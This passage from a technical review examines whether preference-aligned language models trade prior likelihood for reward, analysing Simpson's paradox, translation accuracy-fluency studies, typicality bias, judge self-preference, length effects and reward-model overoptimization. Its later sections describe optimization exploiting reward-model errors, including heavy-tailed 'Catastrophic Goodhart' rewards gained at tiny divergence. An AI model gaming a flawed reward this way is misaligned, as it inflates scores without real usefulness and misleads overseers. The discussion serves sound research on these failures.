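Tan and colleagues resampled 2,000 corpora of 200,000 texts from each pool of 2,000 texts, using the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance step described in the previous section. Average reward and average prior log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.93 across all 50,000 corpora. Higher temperatures gave text with lower prior log-likelihood and higher reward. At a temperature of 1, every truncation rule gave text with higher prior log-likelihood and lower reward than unmodified sampling.

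Tan and colleagues write that nucleus sampling with π = 0.95 gave lower average reward than with π = 0.90, and that they expected this. But their own argument implies the opposite. Setting π = 0.95 removes fewer tokens, so it is closer to unmodified sampling and should give text with lower likelihood and higher reward. Either the sentence swaps the two numbers or the data contain a counterexample. The same sentence appears in the paper's first version, *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024).

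### How much evidence 50,000 corpora contain

In a corpus of 200,000 draws from a pool of 2,000 texts, each text appears about 100 times, give or take 10, so corpora from the same setting are almost identical. Suppose that prior log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 100 nats across the texts of one setting. The averages of the resampled corpora vary by only about 0.22 nats. The average of the original 2,000 texts is uncertain by about 2.2 nats, because another 2,000 texts from the same model would have a different average. The spread of the dots for each setting is therefore ten times smaller than the sampling error.

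The 50,000 dots thus amount to about 25 points, one per setting. If these points were independent, a correlation of −0.93 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to −0.97, which is still strong. But they share their prompts, and their order seems to depend mostly on temperature. If only the five temperatures counted as separate observations, the interval would run from −0.27 to nearly −1.

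The experiment supports the finding that, for this model and this reward model, sampling at higher temperatures produced text with lower prior likelihood and higher reward. Whether the finding extends to other models is unknown. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, although the code is public.

The first version of *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* requires the constant in Proposition 1 to stay the same across sampling settings, since otherwise each setting would have its own trade-off. Changing the temperature changes the constant, because the constant includes the entropy of the output. To satisfy the condition, the first version uses the acceptance step to turn the texts from each setting back into samples from the unmodified aligned model.

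If that correction had worked fully, every setting would have produced samples from the same distribution, and the 25 groups of dots would have merged into one. The final version drops the condition and gives the acceptance step a different target, the whole-string version of each sampling rule. Both versions nevertheless report a correlation of −0.93. Tan and colleagues also got similar results without the acceptance step. Apparently the step made little difference, and the groups are far apart only because the settings produce different text.

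### Why the sign changes

Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship that holds at one level of analysis disappears or reverses at another. Four strings are enough to produce it. Suppose sampling under each of two settings yields two of the strings, equally often. The pairs below give each string's prior log-likelihood and then its reward, in round numbers.

| Setting | Strings | Average |
|---|---|---|
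| Cooler | (−200, 0) and (0, 4) | (−100, 2) |
| Hotter | (−220, 0.5) and (−20, 4.5) | (−120, 2.5) |

Within each setting, the likelier string has the higher reward, and across all four strings the correlation is +0.98. But from the cooler setting to the hotter one, average log-likelihood falls by 20 nats while average reward rises by half a point.

Covariance splits into two parts, which shows where the reversal comes from:

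$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{all strings}) = \underbrace{200}_{\text{within settings}} + \underbrace{(-2.5)}_{\text{between settings}} = 197.5$$

For single strings, the part of the covariance within settings is 200 and the part between settings is −2.5, so the total is positive. Averaging over a corpus of *N* strings divides the part within settings by *N* but does not change the part between settings. The covariance across corpora is therefore 200/*N* − 2.5, which is positive when *N* is below 80 and negative when it is above 80.

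| Strings per corpus | Correlation across corpora from both settings |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.98 |
| 10 | +0.78 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.85 |
| 200,000 | −0.999 |

Every row uses the same strings and settings. With large corpora, the dots for each setting converge to a point, and two points always lie on a line.

The line can slope either way. If each reward at the hotter setting were one point lower, that setting's average would be (−120, 1.5) and the correlation would be positive at every corpus size, though the corpora would be just as typical of their settings as before. Typicality, or more simply the law of large numbers, explains why the dots in each group are so tightly clustered. The slope of the line through the groups depends on how the sampling settings affect reward and likelihood.

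Tan and colleagues conclude that the reversal "arises out of typicality, independently of the true relationship" at the string level. The claim of independence is right for comparisons between settings. Within a single setting, however, independently sampled corpora have the same correlation as their strings. If that correlation is positive, each small group of dots in the Llama 2 data should slope upward, even though the overall trend across groups is downward. Anyone with the data could check this by computing the correlation separately for each setting.

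### The slope and the length of the answers

If the constant in Proposition 1 were the same in all settings, average reward would fall by β for each extra nat of average prior log-likelihood, giving the line a slope of −β. Tan and colleagues report neither the slope of the line through the Llama 2 corpora nor the β used in training, so the two can't be compared. A correlation doesn't determine the slope, because points on a steep line and points on a shallow one can both have a correlation of −0.93. Under the temperature rule from the previous section, raising the temperature should give a slope shallower than −β, so any fitted slope would have been informative.

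Length could also explain the downward line. The experiment used total log-likelihood, which tends to be lower for longer texts. If higher sampling temperatures produce longer answers and the reward model scores fuller answers higher, the averages would show a trade-off unrelated to unusual wording. Tan and colleagues report no per-token likelihoods and no control for length.

A preference for long answers can't fully explain these results, because it would also lower the correlation across single strings, which was +0.38. The two may be compatible because the string-level figure pools answers to 1,000 different prompts. The reward model may give low scores on prompts that call for long answers, but still score the longer answer higher for any one prompt. Tan and colleagues offer a different explanation for the +0.38, that the reward model measures helpfulness and the prior was probably trained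 on similar helpful text. Reporting the correlation within prompts would help decide between these explanations.

### Mistral and a reward that contains the prior

For the third experiment, Tan and colleagues used two models based on Mistral 7B, a prior and its DPO-tuned version. The tuning data were the Multifaceted Collection, 192,000 samples covering preferences about style, informativeness and harmlessness. Since DPO has no separate reward model, they computed the implicit reward from the two models. The paper prints this reward as the ratio *q*/*p*, without the logarithm that its own definition requires. The procedure was otherwise the same, and the correlation across corpora was −0.97.

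This correlation is the strongest of the three but provides the weakest evidence, because log *p* appears on both axes with opposite signs. One axis is log *p*, and the other is the implicit reward, which is log *q* − log *p* up to scale. If the averages of log *p* and log *q* varied equally across settings and were unrelated, the correlation between log *p* and the implicit reward would still be −0.71. If the two averages had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be −0.5, and with equal variances it can never be positive.

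The correlation of −0.97 reflects how the two Mistral models' probabilities respond to temperature. Sampling at a higher temperature makes text less likely under both models, and the implicit reward rises only if log *p* falls faster than log *q*, which evidently happened with little scatter. The correlation doesn't show whether the higher-temperature text was better. Testing that would require showing the text to people or scoring it with a reward model trained separately from both models.

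### Translation, where the signs are the other way round

Tan and colleagues take the idea of Simpson's paradox from research on translation. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) try to resolve a disagreement. Some researchers hold that a translator must sacrifice fluency to capture every detail of the source, while others find that human ratings of accuracy and fluency are so highly correlated that raters can hardly tell the two apart.

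Human raters scored the fluency and accuracy of translations, and probabilities from a translation model gave a second measure of each. In the model-based measure, the fluency of a translation *y* was log *p*(*y*), its log-likelihood without the source. Its accuracy was log *p*(*x* | *y*), the log-probability of recovering the source text *x* from the translation. Three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", which differ only in the verb, show how fluency and accuracy can conflict.

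| Verb | Model fluency | Human fluency | Model accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *gab* | −56.0 | 25.0 | −10.81 | 23.0 |
| *habe … ausgestellt* | −64.0 | 24.7 | −6.13 | 24.3 |
| *stellte … aus* | −70.0 | 23.0 | −6.44 | 25.0 |

The first uses *gab* ("gave"), which is natural but loses the sense of issuing something. The last uses the exact verb, but in a past tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing. Lim and colleagues list eight translations of this sentence, and the correlation between model accuracy and model fluency across them is about −0.92.

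The same pattern held in three collections of human and machine translations. The smallest had 399 source segments, mostly single sentences, and the largest had 11,219, with about ten translations of each. For most segments, model accuracy and model fluency were negatively correlated, but when Lim and colleagues pooled the translations of all the segments in a collection, the correlations were positive (0.625, 0.685 and 0.675). With a second translation model, the pooled correlations were 0.689, 0.703 and 0.801.

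Much of the positive correlation probably comes from length. The eight translations of the refund sentence have fluency scores between −43 and −70 and accuracy scores between −6 and −18. Translations of a longer passage about a charity in Ghana score much lower on both, between −498 and −848 for fluency and between −46 and −121 for accuracy. Pooling the two puts short texts in the upper right of the chart and long ones in the lower left. Lim and colleagues warn that a longer segment gets a lower fluency score even when its wording is idiomatic.

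In the two collections with human ratings, those ratings also showed a trade-off for most segments. The pooled correlation was 0.392 in one collection and −0.085 in the other. Lim and colleagues describe the latter as no correlation and suggest a ceiling effect, since well over half the sentences in that collection received the top score. Scores started at a maximum of 25 and lost points for errors, so length may also have affected them, because a long sentence has more room for errors of both kinds.

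However, segments with a strong trade-off in the model's probabilities did not tend to have a strong trade-off in human ratings. Across segments, the two measures of trade-off had correlations of 0.003 and 0.022. An explanation of the trade-off in probabilities therefore doesn't automatically apply to human ratings.

### How selection creates a trade-off

For the probabilities, Lim and colleagues have a short explanation. By Bayes' rule,

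$$\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The left side is accuracy plus fluency. For a given source, log *p*(*x*) is fixed. Translators and translation systems choose from a small set of good translations, which all have nearly the highest possible *p*(*y* | *x*). Within that set the right side is roughly constant, so if one translation is more accurate than another, it must be less fluent by about the same amount.

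This effect can reverse a positive correlation. Suppose accuracy and fluency are normally distributed across all candidate translations, each with a standard deviation of 10 nats, and their correlation is +0.5. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 17 nats. If only candidates with nearly equal sums are kept, so that the standard deviation of the sum falls to 2 nats, the correlation among the remaining candidates is −0.92, even though no individual translation has changed.

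Lim and colleagues simulated this with numbers drawn from a joint normal distribution in place of texts. For each artificial source, they generated 10,000 candidates and kept the 10% with the highest *p*(*y* | *x*). With one-dimensional data, a very common source showed no trade-off, and more unusual sources showed stronger trade-offs. In simulations with up to eight dimensions, most sources showed a trade-off, while the correlations pooled over sources were positive, between 0.11 and 0.40. Without the selection, most sources still showed a trade-off, though a weaker one, except in the one-dimensional case.

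Real probabilities fit the formula only roughly. For the refund sentence, accuracy plus fluency minus log *p*(*y* | *x*) should equal log *p*(*x*) for every translation. In the published figures, the result ranges from about −49 to −62, because a neural translation model's estimates in the two directions need not be consistent. Log *p*(*y* | *x*) also varies, from −7 to −15, but fluency varies much more, from −43 to −70, so the trade-off still appears.

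The formula has the same structure as the one for aligned models. Fluency corresponds to prior log-likelihood, accuracy to reward divided by β, and *p*(*y* | *x*) to the text's probability under the aligned model. Lim and colleagues therefore describe the exact trade-off discussed earlier, which holds among texts that are equally probable under the aligned model.

It also concerns a different grouping from the one in the Llama 2 experiment. In translation, the groups are source sentences, and the correlation is negative within groups but positive when the groups are pooled. Tan and colleagues' groups are sampling settings, and their negative correlation is between group averages. The closest equivalent to a source sentence would be a prompt. They had about 50 answers to each prompt (two in each of 25 settings), enough to compute a correlation for each prompt, but they report none.

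Those correlations would affect the interpretation of the −0.93. If reward and likelihood are negatively correlated among answers to the same prompt, then the Llama 2 data resemble the translation data, and the +0.38 comes from pooling prompts that differ in difficulty or typical length. If the correlation within prompts is positive, less likely answers to a given prompt tend to have lower reward, and sampling at a higher temperature must raise reward in some way other than by making the text less likely.

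### Accuracy and naturalness across whole systems

Later work on translation moves from single sentences to whole systems. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, define naturalness as a property of everything a system writes. A system is perfectly natural if the overall distribution of its output matches that of original writing in the target language. Accuracy is the average score of its translations on a metric that compares them with the source or with a reference translation. They then ask for the highest accuracy that any system can reach at a given level of naturalness:

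$$A(N) = \max_{Q}\ \text{accuracy}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{naturalness}(Q) \ge N$$

*A*(*N*) cannot increase with *N*, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. If the measure of distance between distributions is convex, the curve is also concave, so accuracy falls fastest where naturalness is highest. Each point on the curve belongs to a different system, unlike in Proposition 1. The theorem allows a flat curve, but Flamich and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely in practice, because the most accurate system's output would have to match ordinary writing exactly. For example, the German *Meine Lehrerin ist nett* is about a female teacher. "My teacher is nice" loses that detail, and "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but is an odd thing to say in English.

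To estimate the curve, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each sentence in an English test set. They scored accuracy with two standard metrics and naturalness with the log-likelihood under a small language model, averaged per token to remove the direct effect of length. For each of many weights, they selected the translation with the highest weighted sum of accuracy and naturalness. The resulting curve fell and was concave. This is a weak test, though, because selecting by weighted sum gives a falling, concave curve for any two scores, unless the same candidate always has the highest value of both.

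Their evidence from real systems comes from WMT24, an annual translation competition where human annotators marked accuracy and fluency errors separately. Among the weaker systems, those with better accuracy also had better fluency, but among the strongest, those with better accuracy tended to have worse fluency, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. An entry by the company Unbabel led on the automatic metrics after its developers had evidently optimized it for one of them. Its accuracy ratings were strong but its fluency suffered, and human judges preferred other systems.

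Part of the reversal near the top follows from the definition of the frontier. No system on the frontier beats another on both measures, so a more accurate one must be less fluent. This is another selection effect, this time among systems. Weak systems can still show a positive relationship because a system far from the frontier has room to improve on both measures at once. A language model early in preference training could in principle be in the same position.

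*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of systems in five sets of human annotations from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. The more accurate system was the less fluent one in 26% to 33% of pairs.

The choice of systems also affects what an overall score appears to measure. In the real data, ranking systems by total errors agreed with ranking them by accuracy for 96% of pairs on average, and with ranking them by fluency for 76%. When Shayegh and colleagues replaced the real systems with synthetic ones that differed mainly in fluency, agreement was 62% with accuracy and 82% with fluency. The Llama 2 correlation also depends on its pool. The pool's five temperatures are widely spaced, so temperature strongly affects the result, and settings that shared one temperature and differed only in truncation might have produced a different correlation.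 For translation, *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) proposes weighting the existing systems unequally to reach a chosen balance between accuracy and fluency, while spreading the weights enough that a few systems don't determine the outcome.

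## Whether better-rated text is likelier under the prior

The covariance rule doesn't determine whether higher-reward strings tend to be more or less likely under the prior, so this has to be measured. If they are more likely, training toward reward raises average prior log-likelihood, at least at first. Most of the evidence comes from ratings by people and other language models. It suggests that raters mildly prefer text with higher likelihood per token. When likelihood is measured over whole strings, a preference for long answers can reverse this relationship.

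### Human ratings of text from unaligned models

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to rate text from GPT-2, a model trained only to predict text. For a given opening, they generated 100 continuations with total log-likelihoods from about −225 to −25. Average ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell. They call the poor quality of the most likely text the likelihood trap. The continuations were all the same length, so length can't explain the rise or the fall.

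They also compared 15 settings of temperature, top-*k* and nucleus sampling, using more than 38,000 paired ratings of 30-token texts. Unmodified sampling produced the most varied text and received the lowest ratings. They attribute the low ratings to likelihood training, which heavily penalizes a model for giving real text a low probability but only lightly penalizes it for giving some probability to bad text. Sampling that favors more likely tokens removes some of the bad text.

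Meister and colleagues, in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, tested their proposal that the best text has an information content near the entropy of human language. They used two models, one fine-tuned on stories and the other on news summaries, neither trained on preferences. Five annotators rated 200 texts per sampling method and task. Highly rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the model's estimated entropy more often than the model's own samples did. The worst-rated texts tended to have much less information, meaning they were too likely under the model. But fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less likely than texts in this band, because most sampling methods favored probable text. The study is therefore good evidence that quality falls at high likelihood, but weak evidence about quality at low likelihood.

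A rating curve with a peak doesn't fix the sign of the covariance. Suppose that ratings fall with the square of the distance between a string's log-likelihood *x* and a peak at *m*. Suppose also that the model's strings have log-likelihoods spread symmetrically around an average μ, with variance σ². Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(x,\, -(x-m)^2\big) = 2\,(m-\mu)\,\sigma^2$$

If ratings peak at a certain log-likelihood, the covariance between rating and log-likelihood is positive when the model's average text is less likely than text at the peak, and negative when it is more likely. Training the model toward higher ratings would move its average log-likelihood toward the peak in both cases.

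If the peak were exactly at the model's own entropy, ordinary samples would be centered on it and the covariance would be zero. The low ratings for unmodified GPT-2 samples suggest that they were less likely than the best text, which would make the covariance positive. The two findings are compatible if GPT-2 has a higher entropy than human language, as one would expect of a model that assigns some probability to text nobody would write. The location of the peak may also differ between tasks, since *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) reports that the relationship between quality and probability is very task-specific.

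### Typicality bias in preference data

More recent work looks for the same preference in the data that developers use for alignment. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favor familiar text even when it is no more useful, and call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people like things they have encountered before and find easily processed statements more truthful. Their model of the reward is

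$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *r*₍true₎ is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within each pair.

The estimate of α uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and helpfulness of each answer. A Bradley–Terry regression on 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating predicted which answer was rated more helpful from the difference in average log-likelihood per token. A second Bradley–Terry regression used 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

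| Base model used as the prior | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 |
| GLM-4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 |
| GLM-4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 |

Among equally correct answers, moving the likelihood difference from one standard deviation below zero to one above raises the predicted chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

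It is less clear that this is a bias, because correctness is only one part of usefulness, and a clearer or more complete answer may also be more likely under the prior. The regressions don't control for length either, which could raise both helpfulness ratings and per-token likelihood.

*Verbalized Sampling* ran a broader test with five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. One of the datasets was annotated by GPT-4 rather than people. The pairs also weren't matched for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been likelier because they were better. Under the covariance rule, any positive association between reward and prior log-likelihood has the same effect on the direction of training, whether it reflects bias or quality.

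### How much sharpening follows

Substituting the biased reward into the formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives

$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\alpha \log p(y)/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta} = p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

When α is positive, the exponent is greater than one, which sharpens the prior. Among answers with equal true usefulness, the model samples from the power distribution discussed earlier, with a temperature of β/(α + β). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 and the temperature 0.15, so the model would give nearly the same answer every time.

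But the fitted α doesn't fit into this formula. The derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole string, while the regression used the average per token. In an answer of *T* tokens, a weight of α on the average is a weight of α/*T* on the total. The exponent for a 200-token answer is therefore

$$1 + \frac{0.57}{200 \times 0.1} = 1.0285$$

The measured bias implies far weaker sharpening than the whole-string formula suggests. The sharpening also doesn't raise the prior to one fixed power, because the exponent is larger for shorter answers.

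The effect could still be large enough to notice. If the total log-likelihoods of 200-token answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 20 nats, their variance is 400. The average log-likelihood rises at a rate equal to this variance as the exponent grows, so increasing the exponent by 0.0285 would raise the average by about 11 nats.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues use sharpening to explain mode collapse, in which an aligned model keeps giving the same few answers, such as one joke about coffee. Mode collapse alone is weak evidence for typicality bias, because supervised fine-tuning can reduce variety without any preference data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on more instruction examples made a model's output less varied in content. They attribute this to the narrow range of content in the fine-tuning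 data.

Fine-tuning can also increase variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the similarity among a model's answers with the similarity among human answers. On programming problems, some models initially produced more varied solutions than humans did, and others produced less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought the variety in both groups closer to the human level. An observed loss of variety can therefore come from typicality bias, the fine-tuning data, or both.

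### Model judges and predictable text

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, and these models may favor predictable text more strongly than people do. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 conversations with pairs of answers and human preferences. They grouped the pairs by the difference in the two answers' perplexity under the model acting as judge, then compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. Most of the six open models in the main test favored answers with lower perplexity, meaning those they found more predictable, and four did so more strongly than people. The relationship was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

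Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges may favor their own answers because those answers are familiar. GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. However, its perplexities weren't available, so the experiment couldn't test whether familiarity explains this gap.

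In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. Across 9,312 judgments, support was 6.7 percentage points higher when judge and writer came from the same family. Same-family answers averaged a log-probability of −0.69 nats per token under the judge, against −1.38 for other answers. Adding the likelihood difference to a regression with controls for quality, style and length reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

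That reduction doesn't prove that likelihood caused the preference. Models in one family may share other habits that correlate with likelihood, and Awuni and colleagues treat the figure as descriptive. To check whether quality explained the preference, they controlled for the human verdict on a subset with human judgments, and the same-family coefficient barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382.

Predictability played a smaller role in other tests. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared English and Chinese answers and found correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. The judge still leaned toward English when perplexity was equal. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges marked whether answers met specific criteria. Their self-preference correlated more with answer length and with their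 ability to recognize their own answers than with perplexity. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that judges' preference for predictable stories changed little during post-training.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without differences in wording. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool. The selections still contained information about which model had made them, but the judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know the source. When the selections were labeled, judges gave higher scores to those labeled as their own, even when the label was false. The result without labels counts against a general preference for anything a model would itself have chosen, but it is compatible with a preference for familiar wording, which the experiment couldn't test.

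### From judges to reward models

These experiments mostly measure likelihood under the judge, but the covariance rule uses likelihood under the prior. The two may be close when the judge and the prior share a base model. The same is true of reward models, whose scores directly affect training.

Reward models seem to keep some preferences from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The two groups ranked words related to agency (such as achievement) and communion (such as connection with others) differently, and the log-probabilities of the underlying language models differed in the same way. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do.

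But a family preference doesn't guarantee a positive covariance among answers to one prompt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that reward models systematically reward or penalize text for resembling particular models' writing styles. One therefore has to check the sign of the covariance for each reward model and prior. This could be done by sampling many answers to each prompt, scoring them under the reward model and the prior, and computing the covariance within prompts. Repeating the calculation on samples from the aligned model would show whether the sign had changed during training.

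### Length can reverse the sign

Longer answers tend to have lower total log-likelihoods, even when their wording is more predictable per token. If longer answers also get higher rewards, reward can rise with per-token likelihood but fall with total likelihood. The KL penalty in RLHF uses total log-likelihoods, so the covariance of reward with total log-likelihood is the one that matters for the tilted distribution.

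Many reward models favor longer answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) lengthened answers while trying to keep their other content unchanged. Preference models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, including length, jargon and vagueness, the average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices. Training against such a reward model could therefore make answers longer than people want.

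Other reward models are biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on correct answers to school mathematics problems, which averaged 171 words, and on padded versions, which averaged 477. An older model scored the padded answers higher, but several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes even lower than concise wrong answers. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

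Such differences in length can easily outweigh differences in wording. The 306 extra words come to roughly 400 tokens. At 0.5 nats per token, they lower total log-likelihood by 200 nats, ten times the standard deviation assumed in the typicality example. The difference in length can be much smaller in ordinary preference data. In one dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The 16-character difference is about four tokens, or 2 nats at the same rate.

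Dividing log-probability by length doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average log-probability per token rose with response length in reasoning data scored by a 4-billion-parameter base model. The scores of a reward model that favors longer responses could therefore correlate positively with per-token likelihood and negatively with total likelihood, even if the model ignored wording. The +0.38 correlation in the Llama 2 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording, as a comparison of equal-length answers to the same prompt would.

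### Whether reward gained far from the prior is real

Even where reward and likelihood trade off, the higher reward of less likely text may be an error in the reward model. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of a limited set of answers, mostly ones that some model was reasonably likely to write. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations, and optimization selects text whose scores are mistakenly high as well as text that is actually better.

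The plot of reward against KL divergence described earlier comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, first released in 2022. A large reward model took the place of human judgment and supplied the gold reward. They used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked both rewards. With *d* = √KL(*q*‖*p*), the following curves fitted the change in gold reward:

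$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. Gold reward first rises and then falls, while the proxy's score can keep rising. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at *d* = *a*/*b*. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). Its slope is infinite at zero, so the formula can't be exact for very small divergences.

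Best-of-*n* sampling moves away from the prior slowly. Its KL divergence is about log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 3.6 nats for 100 samples and only 10 nats for 60,000. In experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more divergence to reach a similar gold reward. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimization. In the same experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it acted much like stopping training early.

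The covariance rule gives a way to locate the peak for tilted distributions. If *g* is the gold reward and *r* is the proxy,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Cov}(r,g)$$

Average gold reward stops rising when the covariance between proxy score and gold reward under the current distribution reaches zero. After that, strings with higher proxy scores tend to have lower gold rewards.

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to cause the downturn. Suppose *r* equals *g* plus an independent error, with *g* and the error both normally distributed. Tilting shifts their averages but not their variances, so the covariance of *r* and *g* always equals Var(*g*). Gold reward then grows linearly with √KL. The proxy overstates the gain, but more optimization still helps. To the extent that the experiments follow the tilted path, the downturn shows that errors become more harmful among high-scoring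 strings.

The horizontal axis in these experiments is divergence, which can increase without a fall in prior log-likelihood. If a reward model overvalues predictable text, as some judges seem to, it would give undeservedly high scores to text that is likely under the prior. So high prior likelihood doesn't guarantee that a reward score is right, even though low prior likelihood is a reason to distrust the score.

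### Heavy-tailed errors and penalties during sampling

Keeping the KL divergence small doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means more useful text either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when rewards have heavy tails, meaning extreme scores are rare but not exponentially rare, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the prior. If the extreme scores are errors, the model can do this while being no more useful than the prior.

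For example, suppose that the probability of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³ under the prior. Strings with rewards above 10,000 then have a total probability of 10⁻¹². A model that writes them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the prior gains at least about 100 points of average reward. The cost is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx 0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-12}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

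A threshold of one million and a frequency of 0.1% give a gain of at least about 1,000 points and a divergence of only 0.03 nats. For rewards like this, the normalizing sum *Z* is infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

Checking each string's log-likelihood may not reveal the problem. If the extreme strings have a total probability of 10⁻¹², each has a log-likelihood of at most −27.6 nats, but an ordinary 200-token answer may be far below that. The extreme strings are rare as a group, but each one may be no less likely than an ordinary answer. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors. Their theorem is therefore a warning about possible rewards and does not explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

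A different penalty excludes this failure if the reward has finite variance under the prior. The chi-squared divergence is the sum of *q*²/*p* over all strings, minus one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathbb{E}_p[r] \le \sqrt{\chi^2(q \,\|\, p)\, \mathrm{Var}_p(r)}$$

A small chi-squared divergence therefore allows only a small gain in average reward. In the first heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is 0.22 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

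Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply this penalty during sampling in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They prove that best-of-*n* can lose true reward when *n* is large and the reward model is imperfect. Their alternative draws many answers from the prior and accepts each with a weight proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold. Because the weight grows linearly with reward rather than exponentially, one badly overrated answer has less influence. They also prove that the method doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows.

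A more direct approach adds *c* log *p*(*y*) to each candidate's reward before choosing the best one. In the tilted distribution, this raises the exponent on the prior to 1 + *c*/β, as a typicality bias of strength *c* would. The added term can protect against reward models that overrate unlikely text, but it worsens the error if they already overrate predictable text. It also favors short answers, because it uses total log-likelihood. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compared several such penalties and found that a simple penalty on length performed better than earlier methods. Some of the benefit of staying near the prior during sampling may therefore come from limiting length.

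## Whether aligned models write text their priors find less likely

The covariance between reward and prior log-likelihood predicts how the ideal tilted distribution would move. For an existing model, one can instead measure the change directly by sampling text from the model and from its prior, then scoring both samples under the prior. So far, these measurements mostly show that text became more likely per token after training. They come from short stories and mathematics, and the models learned from example answers, preference pairs or answer checkers. None learned from a reward model like the one in the Llama 2 experiment.

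### Stories before and after preference training

Nik Khah and Bahreini come closest to measuring the effect of ordinary preference training. They sampled 20 stories per prompt from each of seven checkpoints in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, using ten prompts, a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling (π = 0.95). Eleven of the 1,400 attempts were empty, leaving 1,389 stories. The table gives the stories' average surprisal per token, in nats, under the other family's pretrained model.

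| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.92 | 2.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.74 | 1.58 |
| DPO | 1.78 | 1.60 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 1.77 | no such stage |

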